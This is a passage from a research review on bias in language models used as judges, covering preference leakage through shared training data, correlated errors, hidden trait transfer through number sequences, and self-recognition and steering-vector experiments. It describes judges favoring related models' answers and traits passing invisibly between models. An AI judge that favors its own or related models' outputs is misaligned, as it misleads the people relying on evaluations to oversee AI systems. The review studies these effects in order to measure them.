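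AlpacaEval 2.0 has no ties, so this means the two judges differ by 18.3 points on how often one student beats the other. The score equals that difference when the students are evenly matched and is larger when they are not. If one judge gives the stronger student a 95% win rate and the other gives it 85%, they differ by only 10 points, but the score is 28%.

The score, like the difference of differences in the first section, doesn't show which judge is responsible. A score near zero doesn't rule out bias in either judge, because two judges that favor the same student will agree with each other.

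Averaged over the two benchmarks, the pair of GPT-4o and Gemini scored 23.6% with the Mistral students and 27.9% with the Qwen students. Llama and Gemini scored 16.4% and 21.9%, but GPT-4o and Llama scored only −0.1% and 1.7%. Gemini may therefore be the main source of the bias. Three annotators also compared the students' answers to 100 of the questions. Relative to their majority vote, Gemini favored its own students the most, and Llama favored its own the least. Gemini can't be the only source, though, because Li and colleagues also tested GPT-4o paired with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and that pair scored 10.4% and 11.7%.

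This is much stronger evidence than a correlation. The students started from the same weights and trained on the same prompts, so the judges must have disagreed about them because their training answers came from different sources.

### Closer relatives and larger doses

Li and colleagues then varied the relation between generator and judge, using the Mistral students of GPT-4o and Gemini.

| Relation of generator to judge | Arena-Hard | AlpacaEval 2.0 | Average |
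|---|---|---|---|
| Same model | 28.7% | 18.4% | 23.6% |
| Inheritance, same prompts | 17.8% | 20.7% | 19.3% |
| Inheritance, new prompts | 18.3% | 26.3% | 22.3% |
| Same family, same series | 10.1% | 7.6% | 8.9% |
| Same family, different series | 3.3% | 2.2% | 2.8% |

For the inheritance rows, the student models answered 30,000 prompts, and new Mistral models were trained on those answers. The new models were trained on no text from GPT-4o or Gemini, yet the score was almost as high as before. Leakage can therefore pass through an intermediate model, which makes it harder to trace.

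In the family rows, GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Flash still wrote the training data, but other models judged. The score was 8.9% with GPT-4 Turbo and Gemini 1.5 Pro as judges, and 2.8% with the older GPT-3.5 Turbo and Gemini 1.0 Pro. Li and colleagues attribute the drop to the older judges being more distantly related to the models that wrote the data. But the older models are also weaker judges, and weak judging lowers this score. For example, two judges that picked winners at random would each give every student a 50% win rate on average, for a score of zero.

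Small differences in the table mean little. When Li and colleagues reworded the judging prompt, the score for GPT-4o and Gemini on Arena-Hard rose from 28.7% to 38.7%. The same caution applies to their finding that smaller students generally show more leakage, because the score for Llama 3 students fell only from 26.8% at 1 billion parameters to 23.4% at 8 billion.

Li and colleagues provide more convincing evidence by varying how much of the training data came from one generator. They kept the training set at 30,000 examples and let the generator's answers make up 10%, 30%, 50% or 70% of it, filling the rest with human-written answers or answers from a mixture of other models. The score rose with the generator's share, with no clear threshold below which leakage disappeared. They call the relationship "directly proportional". A correlation over four shares can't support a claim that strong,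 but the direction is what one would expect if the data are the cause.

### What the students copied

Li and colleagues tested which features cause the preference by having Qwen3-8B rewrite the students' answers to remove their style, format or wording while keeping the content. For the GPT-4o and Gemini pair, the score fell from 17.5% to 9.0% without the original style, 9.8% without the format and 11.2% without the wording. For Llama and Gemini, removing either the style or the format lowered the score from 18.8% to about 14.5%, while removing the wording hardly lowered it.

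A good part of the leakage therefore comes from presentation. In these cases, style matching and training-data overlap are two stages of one process, in which the student learns its style from the data and the judge then rewards that style. The experiment can't separate the effects of style, format and wording, though. The three reductions for GPT-4o and Gemini add up to 22.5 points, more than the whole score, so the rewrites must have removed some of the same things. A control rewrite that kept all three features would show how much of the drop comes simply from having another model rewrite the answers.

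Leakage was smallest for questions with definite answers, such as maths, and larger for writing and programming. If students gained mainly by repeating their generator's factual errors, one would expect the reverse, because the judge has a specific mistake to accept when a question has a definite answer.

One result from Li and colleagues may reflect self-preference rather than leakage. They compared GPT-4's judgments with human preference labels on pairs of answers and calculated its error bias, which is how often it wrongly favored a "target" answer minus how often it wrongly favored the other. Paraphrasing the text before judging did not reduce this bias, which went from 17.8 to 18.7, but a correction estimated from similar labelled examples reduced it to 7.3. According to the appendix, each pair has one answer by GPT-4 and one by a model trained on GPT outputs. If so, the error bias measures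 GPT-4's preference for its own answers over that model's.

Training on a generator's verdicts had a smaller effect than training on its text. In another version, the students first learned from human-written answers, then trained on GPT-4o's or Gemini's choices between existing pairs of answers. The score was 5.2%, compared with 23.6% for students trained on the generators' own answers. This kind of training is closer to the reward signals in the previous section than to shared text. The comparison isn't exact, because preference training may have changed the students less overall. When a student only saw four of the generator's answers in its prompt, without any training, the score was −2.7%.

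A judge might also score a student model's answer higher because it recognises the student. Li and colleagues tested this by asking each judge whether an answer came from a model trained on its data, or which of two answers did.

| Judge | One answer | Two answers |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 41.0% | 52.0% |
| Gemini 1.5 | 53.2% | 44.2% |
| Llama 3.3 | 41.8% | 29.8% |

They conclude that the judges do about as well as random guessing. This is true of GPT-4o and Gemini, the pair with the highest leakage, so leakage doesn't seem to require a judge that can identify whose student wrote the text. But Llama's 29.8% accuracy is too low for guessing between two options. Llama may be detecting a real difference and drawing the wrong conclusion from it, unless a preference for one position or unusable replies explain the figure.

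After training on labelled examples, BERT, a small text classifier, could tell which of the three students had written an answer 82.4% of the time, compared with 33% for guessing. The judges had no labelled examples, so this comparison doesn't show that BERT detects something they can't. A feature of an answer may also affect a judge's scores even if the judge can't say which student it came from when asked.

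### Two judges with the same training data

If different training data give models different preferences, training two models on the same data should make their verdicts more alike. Chen and colleagues, who introduced the DBG score, tested this by fine-tuning Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B on the same conversation dataset, UltraChat-200k. Each model then compared its own answers with the other's. Llama's DBG score fell from 10.5% to 2.1%, and Qwen's from 2.1% to 1.1%.

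The paper attributes the earlier scores to the assistant versions of the two models but then gives different scores for them, 6.1% and 7.6%, so the earlier scores probably belong to the pretrained versions. If so, part of Llama's improvement may come from learning to follow a grading prompt, since near-random judging can produce a high DBG score.

The assistant versions are a better comparison because they can already judge. Their scores were also higher than those of the models trained on UltraChat, but the two groups differ in training method as well as data. A cleaner control would train the two models on separate datasets of the same size and kind. If their scores fell just as far, sharing data wouldn't explain the drop.

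The result is also ambiguous because only two models took part. Shared data may have led each judge to score the other's answers higher, which is how data overlap would favor a related model. Or the two models' answers may have become so similar that the judges had little basis for preferring either. Adding answers from a third model with different training data would help distinguish these explanations, because a judge that scores its partner's answers higher because of shared data should also score them above the third model's.

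Chen and colleagues suggest that the remaining self-preference arises during pretraining. But with 500 questions, scores of 2.1% and 1.1% correspond to about ten and five verdicts, which could easily be due to chance.

### Similar models and shared mistakes

Most evaluations involve models whose training data nobody outside the developer has seen. Researchers can still measure how alike two models behave and ask whether judges favor the models most like them. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, did this with a similarity measure for multiple-choice questions called CAPA:

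$$\kappa_p=\frac{c_{\text{obs}}-c_{\text{exp}}}{1-c_{\text{exp}}}$$

The observed agreement $c_{\text{obs}}$ is the probability that the two models would choose the same option if each sampled an answer from its own probabilities. The expected agreement $c_{\text{exp}}$ is the agreement that two unrelated models with the same accuracies would reach. Suppose each model puts all its probability on one option and is right 60% of the time, and every question has ten options. Unrelated models would both be right on 36% of questions and choose the same wrong option on another 0.4 × 0.4/9 = 1.8%, so $c_{\text{exp}}$ is 0.378. If the two models agree on 65% of questions, $\kappa_p$ is (0.65 − 0.378)/(1 − 0.378) = 0.44.

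Nine judges graded answers from 39 models to 8,707 questions from MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU. The models answered each question twice, first as multiple choice and then in free text. The multiple-choice answers were used to calculate similarity and accuracy. Each judge marked the free-text answers right or wrong without seeing the correct answers. The judges' scores correlated strongly with similarity (average $r$ = 0.84).

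Much of the correlation between a model's score and its similarity to the judge arises because better models are right more often, which earns them higher scores, and also resemble a capable judge more closely. After controlling for accuracy, the correlation was still between 0.35 and 0.65, depending on the judge, so similarity accounts for about 12% to 42% of the variation in scores that accuracy leaves unexplained. Some of that could still reflect quality, since multiple-choice accuracy is only an approximate guide to whether a model's free-text answers were right.

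Qwen2.5-72B marked 71% of Qwen2.5-7B's answers as correct but only 67% of Llama-3.1-70B's, even though Qwen2.5-7B had scored lower on the multiple-choice version of the questions (41% versus 51%).

Goel and colleagues call this affinity bias, after the tendency of human interviewers to prefer candidates like themselves. But shared mistakes alone could produce the correlation, because CAPA counts two models as similar when they make the same mistakes, and a judge without the correct answer tends to accept the mistakes it would make itself.

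For example, suppose a judge answers 80 of 100 questions correctly and accepts only the answers that match its own. An author model gets 60 right, 55 of them on questions the judge also gets right and 5 on questions the judge gets wrong. Both are wrong on another 15 questions. If they give the same wrong answer on 5 of these, the judge accepts 55 + 5 = 60 answers, which is the correct total. If they give the same wrong answer on 12, it accepts 67. The author model gains seven points even though the judge has no preference for its style.

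A judge that shares a model's blind spots will score its answers higher than a judge with different blind spots would. This isn't favoritism, since the judge would accept the same mistakes from any model. Training-data overlap can still be the cause, because shared text is one way for two models to learn the same mistake. The disagreement is over whether overlap transmits errors or preferences. Giving the judge the correct answers should fix shared errors but may do little about shared preferences.

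Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, show that models share mistakes often enough to distort scores when one model judges another. On Stanford's HELM leaderboard, two models that both got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 60% of the time, compared with 33% by chance. On a larger leaderboard run by Hugging Face, the rate was 42%, compared with 13% by chance. When Kim and colleagues used one model's answers as the answer key, models less accurate than this judge scored too high, especially those from the same company as the judge. More accurate models scored too low, because the key marked their correct answers wrong where the judge had made a mistake.

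Most of this agreement is common to models in general. Models from the same company agreed about 7 points more on the Hugging Face leaderboard and 2 points more on HELM, after accounting for accuracy and other known features. More accurate models also shared more errors, even across companies. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026) found the same tendency when models act as judges. The errors of ten judges had an average correlation of 0.21, and those of the accurate frontier judges were more strongly correlated, even across providers. Only the smaller part of this agreement that is specific to a pair of models can explain why one judge favors a particular author model.

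Kuai, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *A Statistical Framework for Auditing Behavioral Dependence and Induced Bias*, tried to isolate the errors that models share. One measure counts how often two models fail the same question beyond what its difficulty predicts, giving more weight to easy questions. The other counts how often they choose the same wrong option beyond its general popularity. The researchers calculated both for 18 models on biology and psychology questions, then had three of the models judge answers on law and business. The judges' approval was less reliable for models with which they shared more failures, with rank correlations of 0.51 and 0.52.

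Using separate questions is a good precaution, but Kuai and colleagues measure reliability as the share of accepted answers that are correct. That share is lower for weak author models even when the judge is even-handed. Suppose a judge accepts 90% of right answers and 30% of wrong ones, whoever wrote them. Then 92% of accepted answers are correct for an author model that is right 80% of the time, compared with 75% for one that is right half the time. If weaker models also share more failures with the judges, this effect could explain part of the correlation. Kuai and colleagues say that their audit doesn't establish where the dependence comes from.

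Shared training data is only one possible source of correlated errors between judges. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) found such errors even between LLM judges and another type of judging model. It lists shared training as a possible reason, along with overly literal reading, unstated grading conventions and a reluctance to give top marks.

One could separate preferences from shared errors by repeating Goel and colleagues' analysis on only the questions that the judge itself answers correctly. If the judge still accepts more wrong answers from similar models, shared errors can't be the reason.

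### Traits that leave no visible trace

Style, opinions and errors are, in principle, visible in the training text, but some experiments suggest that a model can also pass on a trait through unrelated text. In *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) re-examined one such experiment by Cloud and colleagues (2025). A teacher model instructed to love cats continued sequences of random numbers. The researchers removed everything except numbers and separators, then fine-tuned a student model on what remained. After fine-tuning, the student answered "cat" more often when asked for its favorite animal.

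If this worked for preferences about answers, checking the training data for a teacher's style would not be enough. But Nief and colleagues found that the effect is fragile. They used low-rank adapters, whose rank sets how many new weights the student learns. When wolves were the favorite animal, Qwen2.5-7B named them 8.9% of the time before this training, 50.4% after training at rank 32, and only 10.3% after training at rank 512. The effect disappeared when they trained all the weights. It also depended on the prompt. The rank-32 rate fell to 12.9% when the student trained with Qwen's default system prompt and then answered without it.

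These results come from small open models. Cloud and colleagues also found the effect in GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, and OpenAI doesn't publish how its fine-tuning service works, so Nief and colleagues' explanation may not cover those cases.

Even so, hidden signals are an unlikely cause of preference leakage. A shared base model seems to matter for hidden signals, since Kim and Choi detected no transfer between model families in the related experiment with judges' scores. But preference leakage did cross families in Li and colleagues' study, where the students were Mistral and Qwen models and the generators came from OpenAI, Google and Meta. Rewriting the visible style also reduced the leakage.

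### The provenance problem

To show that data overlap caused a particular score shift, one needs to know what the author model was trained on and have a comparison student trained on an unrelated generator's outputs, with the same prompts and number of examples. The shift should also grow with the related generator's share of the data. Li and colleagues come close to meeting these conditions, but only for students they trained themselves, and they can't guarantee that the generators are unrelated. For instance, if Llama 3.3 was trained on GPT outputs, that could explain why GPT-4o and Llama barely disagreed about each other's students.

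For released models, the first condition usually isn't met. Li and colleagues note that most developers don't disclose their training data and that few teacher-student pairs are publicly documented. To check a real leaderboard, they had to rely on Vicuna, a family of early open models distilled from GPT-series outputs. AlpacaEval 2.0, with GPT-4 as its judge, ranked the three Vicuna models an average of 1.33 places higher than human voters did. The sample and the difference are too small to establish anything, especially without knowing how much the rankings of unrelated models differed between the two.

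Shared errors can suggest that two models are connected. Kim and colleagues found that Google's text-unicorn and Palmyra X V3, from the company Writer, gave the same wrong answer on 99.87% of the questions that both got wrong. The figure was 97% for two Llama models, one of which Meta built from a close relative of the other. Kim and colleagues know of no publicly stated relationship between the Google and Writer models. Such close agreement is hard to explain by chance, but it doesn't show whether the models share weights, training data or a teacher model.

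Training text can also help identify a teacher model's bias. In *Towards Identifying the Dataset Biases Causing Phantom Transfer*, Jürß and Liò (2026) could often identify the topic of the bias from a dataset with every explicit mention of it removed, though much less reliably when they didn't know which model was the teacher. This approach requires access to the dataset, which outsiders don't have for closed models.

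An outsider can still buy answers from a closed model, train a student model on them, and measure how much the closed model favors that student when judging. This estimates how much leakage the closed model's text can cause. It can't show whether another company trained on that text, or how much of it they used, so the size of the effect in a particular commercial model is unknown unless the developer documents its training data.

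## Self-recognition and authorship labels

The causes covered so far can raise a judge's scores for its own answers even if the judge can't identify them as its own. Self-recognition can raise those scores only if the judge can distinguish its own text from other text, does so while grading without being asked who wrote the answer, and gives a higher score because it attributes the text to itself.

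Researchers have tested the first and third links fairly directly, by asking a model who wrote a text or by telling it. Both methods mention authorship in the prompt, so neither shows what happens in ordinary grading, where the prompt doesn't mention it. A model that can identify a text's author when asked may not do so while grading.

### Picking out one's own summary

The idea that self-recognition causes self-preference comes mainly from Panickssery and colleagues. They had GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and a small Llama 2 model summarise 1,000 news articles from each of two datasets, XSUM (one-sentence summaries) and CNN/DailyMail (three or four short highlights). Each model saw its own summary beside one from another model or the dataset's human summary, and had to say which it had written. A separate prompt asked which it preferred. The scores below are the probability the model gave to its own summary,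 averaged over both orders of presentation, so 0.5 is chance.

| Model | Recognition, XSUM | Preference, XSUM | Recognition, CNN/DailyMail | Preference, CNN/DailyMail |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 0.67 | 0.71 | 0.75 | 0.91 |
| GPT-3.5 | 0.54 | 0.58 | 0.48 | 0.43 |
| Llama 2 | 0.51 | 0.51 | 0.51 | 0.51 |
| GPT-3.5 trained to recognise its XSUM summaries | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.74 | 0.75 |
| GPT-3.5 trained to recognise its CNN/DailyMail summaries | 0.76 | 0.79 | 0.96 | 0.97 |
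| GPT-3.5 trained to pick the longer CNN/DailyMail summary | 0.57 | 0.57 | 0.17 | 0.19 |
| GPT-3.5 trained to pick the CNN/DailyMail summary with more vowels | 0.61 | 0.59 | 0.18 | 0.17 |

Before fine-tuning, only GPT-4 was clearly better than chance at distinguishing its own summaries from others. Llama 2's answers on CNN/DailyMail depended entirely on the order of the summaries. All three models were best at distinguishing their own summaries from human ones, but this result matters little for a leaderboard where every answer comes from an LLM. When given one summary at a time, GPT-4 labeled almost all of them, including its own, as written by someone else.

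Panickssery and colleagues then fine-tuned GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 on pairs from 500 articles, with the correct author as the target answer. GPT-3.5's recognition and preference rose together, even on the dataset it hadn't trained on. This is the main evidence for the causal hypothesis. (The paper's list of main findings puts both models above 90% accuracy after training, but Llama 2's recognition scores in the detailed results range from 0.45 to 0.79.)

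The bottom two rows of the table suggest another explanation. They show copies of GPT-3.5 trained only on length or vowels, not on authorship. When asked which CNN/DailyMail summary they had written, these copies usually picked the one they hadn't, and they preferred that one about as often. The prompts are all much alike, with two summaries, a short question and an instruction to answer only "1" or "2". A model trained on hundreds of them may learn one rule and apply it to every question. Recognition and preference would then rise and fall together because the model gives the same answer to both questions.

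Panickssery and colleagues included these copies as controls. The results fall on the same line as the others, which they count as support for their view. The controls do show that fine-tuning doesn't automatically raise self-preference. But the one-rule explanation also predicts a line on which preference roughly equals recognition. On individual XSUM pairs, the correlation between GPT-3.5's two answers rose from 0.41 before training to 0.74 after the full recognition training on XSUM, which fits that explanation too.

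A better control would train a copy of the model on the question "Which summary did you *not* write?" The copy would learn the same distinction, but the correct answer would always be the other summary. If it still came to prefer its own summaries, recognition would be the likely reason. If it came to prefer the other summaries, the training would have taught it which summary to pick, and the original result would be weak evidence that recognition causes the preference.

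The preference itself is also somewhat doubtful, since GPT-4 showed no excess preference for its own XSUM summaries when Roytburg and colleagues applied their error baseline.

### Claiming the better text

A model can also pass an authorship test by claiming whichever text it rates higher. Preference would then produce the appearance of recognition, the reverse of the proposal that recognition causes preference. Davidson and colleagues (2024) reached roughly this conclusion in *Self-Recognition in Language Models*, using a different set of prompts. According to *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026), they found no consistent self-recognition, and models picked the answer they considered best, regardless of who wrote it.

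Panickssery and colleagues tested whether fine-tuning improved a model's summaries, which could have made them easier for the model to claim as its own. It didn't improve them, since the evaluators slightly preferred the summaries from before fine-tuning. This test doesn't show whether a model claims the summary it prefers.

*Know Thyself?* (Bai, Shrivastava and colleagues, 2025) found even less sign of self-recognition. Ten models, including GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, each wrote 100 texts of about 100 words and 100 of about 500. Every model then read all the texts and answered whether it had written each one and which of the ten models had.

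On the yes-or-no question, average accuracy was 82% for the short texts and 72% for the long ones. Bai and colleagues compare this with the 90% a model would get by always answering no, since nine in ten texts were not its own. This is a harsh standard, because a model that labelled 80% of its own texts and 20% of everyone else's as its own would score only 80%, even though it clearly had some ability to recognise its own writing.

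The F1 score is more informative here. It combines two shares: how many of the texts a model labels as its own are actually its own, and how many of its own texts it labels correctly. The model in the example would score 44%, and one that labeled every text as its own would score 18%. All ten models scored below 30%, so any recognition was weak.

When the models had to name the author, they were right between 10% and 11% of the time, compared with 10% for guessing. For the longer texts, 97.7% of their answers named a GPT or Claude model, although those families had written 40% of the texts. In their printed reasoning, some of the models often associated good writing with GPT and Claude and treated other families as lesser, which helps to explain the skew.

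But a model could detect its own style and still name the wrong author if it didn't know its own name. GPT-5 at one point dismissed "gpt-5" as a model that didn't exist yet, and GLM-4.5, from the Chinese company Z.ai, called itself Claude in half of the trials when Bai and colleagues asked who it was. Bai and colleagues acknowledge that developers may also have trained their models not to claim authorship. GPT-5 denied writing one text on the grounds that claiming a text without certainty "isn't a good idea".

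Bai and colleagues conclude that self-recognition is probably not the main reason for self-preference. Their results weaken the self-recognition explanation, but the study tested only whether models recognized their own texts, not whether the same models preferred them.

### Why the tests disagree

In *Self-Generated Text Recognition*, St. Amand, Canavan and colleagues (2026) varied the test format to try to explain these conflicting results. They used up to 21 models and 250 prompts covering summaries, conversation, safety questions and code. As in the summary study, models recognized their own text better when they compared two texts than when they saw one. They also did better when both texts appeared in the user's message than when the researchers inserted them as the model's own earlier replies. Pairwise grading normally presents both texts in the user's message, so the low scores from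 other formats may understate how well a judge can recognize its own text.

Much of the apparent recognition still came from differences in quality. St. Amand and colleagues measured ability by each model's Elo rating on the Arena leaderboard (formerly Chatbot Arena), which is based on human votes. A model rated 100 points above another wins about 64% of the time. In pairwise tests with the texts in the user's message, a model's recognition accuracy rose by about 15 percentage points for every 100 points it was rated above its opponent.

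Against much stronger opponents, models' accuracy at recognising their own text fell below 50%. A model that guessed would score about 50%, so these models must have been claiming the stronger model's text as their own. Recognition and preference were also closely linked in the pairwise format, where differences in one accounted for 61% to 89% of the variation in the other, depending on the type of task.

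Against an opponent with the same rating, though, 21 of 23 model configurations were still estimated to pick their own text more than half the time. St. Amand and colleagues take this as evidence that some recognition remains after accounting for quality. That may be right, but the ratings reflect people's preferences, while a model that claims the better text will judge by its own. If it favors its own style, it will prefer its text to an equally rated opponent's and claim it for that reason. Style matching could therefore produce above-chance recognition without a separate ability to identify authorship.

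Pairs in which the judge prefers the other text can help separate self-recognition from preference. If the judge still labels its own text as its own, it must be using something other than preference. If this rarely happens, that would mean its authorship labels mostly reflect which text it thinks is better.

### Training judges to claim another model's text

St. Amand and colleagues also repeated the fine-tuning experiment with a harder test of preference. They trained three open models to recognise their own text, then had them rank several models' answers to the 805 AlpacaEval requests. The ranking prompt is quite different from a choice between "1" and "2", so a rule learned for one format is less likely to carry over unchanged.

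After pairwise training on general conversations, OpenAI's GPT-OSS 20B ranked its own answers 0.76 places higher on average, and Qwen 3.0 30B ranked its own 0.45 places higher. Llama 3.1 8B ranked its own answers lower after five of the seven kinds of training. The gains in rank were smaller and less consistent when the training format or the type of text was less like the ranking task.

In another version, they trained GPT-OSS 20B to claim Qwen's text as its own. It then ranked Qwen's answers 1.14 places higher. When they trained Qwen to claim text from the larger GPT-OSS 120B, it ranked that model's answers 0.33 places higher. Both judges came to favor text they hadn't written, so the change can't depend on the judge actually being the author.

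St. Amand and colleagues argue that preference follows authorship, since the judges came to favor whichever model's text they had learned to identify as their own. But the training also rewarded the judges for picking text with Qwen's or GPT-OSS's features, which might be enough to raise that text in a ranking. One could test this by training a judge to pick out Qwen's text in answer to a question unrelated to the judge itself, such as "Which text belongs to group B?" If Qwen's answers rose just as far in the ranking, the claim of authorship would have had no additional effect.

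This experiment comes closest of the fine-tuning studies to testing the full claim, because it includes grading in which the judge isn't asked who wrote the answers. It shows that training on authorship can change later rankings, but not that judges without this training attribute answers to themselves as they grade.

### A direction for "I wrote this"

Researchers can also look for self-recognition in a model's activations, the lists of numbers that each layer uses to represent each token. If the activations differ consistently between texts the model labels as its own and texts it labels as someone else's, researchers can calculate the average difference as a vector, then add it to the activations or remove it from them to see how the model's answers change.

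Ackerman and Panickssery (2024), in *Inspection and Control of Self-Generated-Text Recognition Ability in Llama3-8b-Instruct*, first tested whether a small Meta model could tell its own text from human text when it saw one text at a time. (This is Nina Panickssery, not the Arjun Panickssery who led the summary study.) The model was right 57% to 66% of the time on three datasets and no better than chance on a fourth. The pretrained version was at chance on all four, so the instruct version probably learned during post-training what its own output looks like.

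At first, the model could also tell its text from that of other LLMs, partly because its own answers tended to be longer. When the researchers trimmed all the texts to the same length, the model lost most of this ability but could still tell its text from human text.

The vector is the model's average activation on its own texts minus its average activation on human texts, computed from 290 pairs on which the model had answered correctly. Adding the vector at around the middle of the network made the model claim to have written every text it saw, and subtracting it made the model deny writing any of them. When shown a news report about election lawsuits, the unmodified model guessed that a journalist had written it. With the vector added, it replied, "I think that I wrote this!"

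Removing the vector lowered the rate of claims from about 50% to below 30%, so the model normally uses something along this direction when it answers. Adding the vector had no effect on an unrelated yes-or-no task, so a general tendency to agree is an unlikely explanation.

Ackerman and Panickssery also added the vector only to the tokens of the text being judged. This changed which of two texts the model claimed to have written. The model replied "1" or "2", and neither means "mine" in itself, so the vector must affect how the model represents the text as well as its choice of reply. Removing the vector from the texts had a much weaker effect. The model became less confident in the correct answer in only 53% to 58% of trials, where 50% would mean no effect.

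Whether the vector represents "mine" or just "written by an assistant" is less clear. The texts that activated it most were cheerful and conversational, and those at the opposite end were unpleasant or highly technical. Most chatbots write in a cheerful, conversational style, so a bonus for sounding like an assistant would cancel out when comparing judges, like any other shared preference. To favor its own answers over another assistant's, a judge would have to tell the two apart, and this model could barely do so when length was equal.

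### The same model in different roles

*The Assistant as a Privileged Persona* (G., 2026) examined what counts as "self" in a larger model, Llama 3.1 70B. The model assigned a probability of 0.85 to 0.88 to having written its own one-sentence summaries and close to zero to having written human ones. The probabilities were similarly high for summaries from its pretrained version, so the model attributed to itself text it could have written as well as text it did write.

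G. then instructed the model to play 22 characters, such as a librarian, a pirate and Shakespeare, and had each write summaries of the same 30 articles. In its default assistant character, the model identified the librarian's summaries as its own with probability 0.89 and the pirate's with probability 0.05, although both came from the same weights. The model recognised the assistant's way of writing, so a judge may fail to recognise answers from its own weights if a developer has given the author model a strongly different character.

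The assistant's claims were closely related to entropy, a measure of how uncertain a model is about the next token. For each character, G. subtracted the entropy when the model read the text in that role from the entropy when it read the text as the assistant:

$$\Delta H_p = H_{\text{assistant}}(\text{text}_p) - H_p(\text{text}_p)$$

A pirate's summary is hard for the assistant to predict but easy for the pirate, so the gap between the two in prediction difficulty is large. Across the 22 characters, the correlation between this gap and the assistant's claims was −0.81.

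This makes self-recognition harder to separate from the familiarity explanation in the section on style matching. If a judge identifies its own text partly by how predictable it is, then predictability could raise a score directly or by helping the judge recognize the text. Ackerman and Panickssery had found only weak correlations, at most 0.16, between perplexity and the smaller model's authorship claims. But perplexity depends on which token actually follows, while entropy describes the model's uncertainty before each token. G.'s characters also differ far more in style than two ordinary assistants do, which would make any relationship easier to see.

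Predictability can't be the whole explanation in either model. G. found that Llama 3.1 70B had very low entropy on famous passages, such as the Declaration of Independence, but still correctly denied writing them.

When the model played a distinctive character, the corresponding gap between reader and writer no longer predicted its claims. Playing a pirate, the model claimed to have written the dragon's summaries with probability 0.97, but playing a dragon, it claimed the pirate's with probability only 0.30. A better predictor was how much easier the text was to predict for the character than for the assistant. G. tried replacing the assistant with 22 other characters as the reference, and none worked as well across the distinctive characters. He speculates that the model compares two hypotheses, "my current character wrote this" and "the assistant wrote this".

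G. also steered the model along a direction associated with entropy. Pushing strongly towards low entropy at all positions made the model claim authorship of both its own summaries and human ones with a probability of 0.99. Pushing the other way lowered both probabilities to about 0.05.

This shows that the intervention can control the model's answer, but not that it can control recognition. Before the intervention, the model's average probability of claiming authorship was 0.85 for its own summaries and 0.16 for human ones, a difference of 0.69. After a strong intervention in either direction, the difference was almost zero. The intervention changed how willing the model was to say "me" and left it almost unable to tell the texts apart. The same caution applies to Ackerman and Panickssery's success in making their model claim every text.

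The location of the effect is also odd. Steering only the tokens before the summary raised the model's claims of authorship for human text from 0.16 to 0.71. Steering only the summary never made the model claim human text, and steering it in either direction made the model disown its own summaries. No single measure of entropy or surprise had a correlation of more than about 0.6 with the claims. G. concludes that recognition probably depends on several signals spread over the context. The steering test used only 20 summaries of each kind, and he could not identify the mechanism.

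### Does any of this happen during grading?

Neither study of activations can answer this, because both prompted the model to say who wrote the text, not to grade it. The nearest thing to evidence is Ackerman and Panickssery's finding that, in the early layers, the model's own text activated the vector more than human text did even without a prompt. So some of the relevant information is present even when the model isn't asked who wrote the text.

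But a model can have this information without using it. The pretrained version showed the same early activation but couldn't recognise its own text. In the assistant, the signal became linked to the answer only around the middle layers, in a prompt that asked about authorship. We don't know whether something similar happens when the prompt asks for a score from 1 to 10. One could test this by removing the vector while the model grades and checking whether its scores for its own answers fall relative to those it gives other models' answers.

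A model might also recognize its own answer by comparing it with what it was about to write. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* reports that models can check a reply attributed to them against activations from earlier in the conversation, which reflect what they had intended to say. An ordinary judge can't do this because the answer comes from a separate session, whose activations it doesn't have.

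Behavioral evidence also does not clearly separate self-recognition from preference. In rubric grading, Pombal and colleagues found that judges showed stronger self-preference on outputs they identified as their own in a separate prompt. Self-recognition could explain this, but the same pattern would appear if judges attributed outputs to themselves because they rated them highly.

### Story ingredients without an author's wording

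The cleanest evidence for the third link comes from Chae and colleagues, whose labels appeared in the first section. Labels on ordinary answers are hard to interpret because an answer's style may suggest a different author from the one on the label. Chae and colleagues avoided this problem by having models choose from existing text rather than write their own. They gave each of ten models a fixed pool of 200 one-sentence story constraints, describing events, characters, settings or styles, and asked for the 20 most useful for a single story. Each model did this 30 times, producing 300 sets in all.

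Every model worked from the same sentences, so a set contained none of the model's own wording. The models' choices were still distinctive enough for a simple classifier, which compared each set with the most similar others, to identify the right model 50.7% of the time, compared with 10% for guessing.

In the first experiment, all ten models judged all 300 sets without labels, three times each. They scored each set from 1 to 7 on originality, coherence, whether the elements depended on each other and whether the story was worth telling. Seven of the ten gave their own sets higher average scores than other models' sets. Moonshot's Kimi K2.6 had the largest gap, 1.09 points, but nearly every judge scored Kimi's sets highly. At the other extreme, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B scored its own sets 0.90 points lower than the rest.

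Chae and colleagues used a regression to adjust for each judge's severity and the general quality of each model's sets, and estimated the remaining self-preference at +0.181 points. The estimate fell to +0.003 when they excluded Llama 4 Maverick and Mistral Large 3, which had put at least 81% of their ratings on two adjacent scores in every category.

A judge with almost no preferences can appear to favor its own sets. Suppose a judge gives every set a 6, and the other judges score that judge's own sets a point below average. The regression predicts that the judge will also score its own sets a point lower. Because the judge still gives them a 6, the one-point difference looks like favoritism. This is the same problem as with the coin-tossing judge in the section on judge error.

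The result is less certain than the +0.003 figure suggests. Chae and colleagues also fitted a model to all ten judges that let self-preference vary by judge. The average stayed at +0.181, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.08 to 0.44, and the standard deviation between judges was 0.41. Some judges may therefore favor their own sets while others mark them down. Ten judges are too few to estimate the average precisely.

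The blind experiment also can't show whether the judges failed to recognize the author or recognized it with no effect on their scores. The classifier could often identify whose set it was, but nobody asked the judges to do so. Chae and colleagues suspect that the signal was too weak for the judges to notice.

They also take the result as evidence against the familiarity explanation, reasoning that a judge's own selections should be the most familiar to it. But they didn't measure how predictable each judge found the sets, and the differences may have been slight because the sentences came from the same pool and were in random order. The result is at least compatible with style matching, since average self-preference mostly disappeared in a task with no style to match.

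### What the labels did

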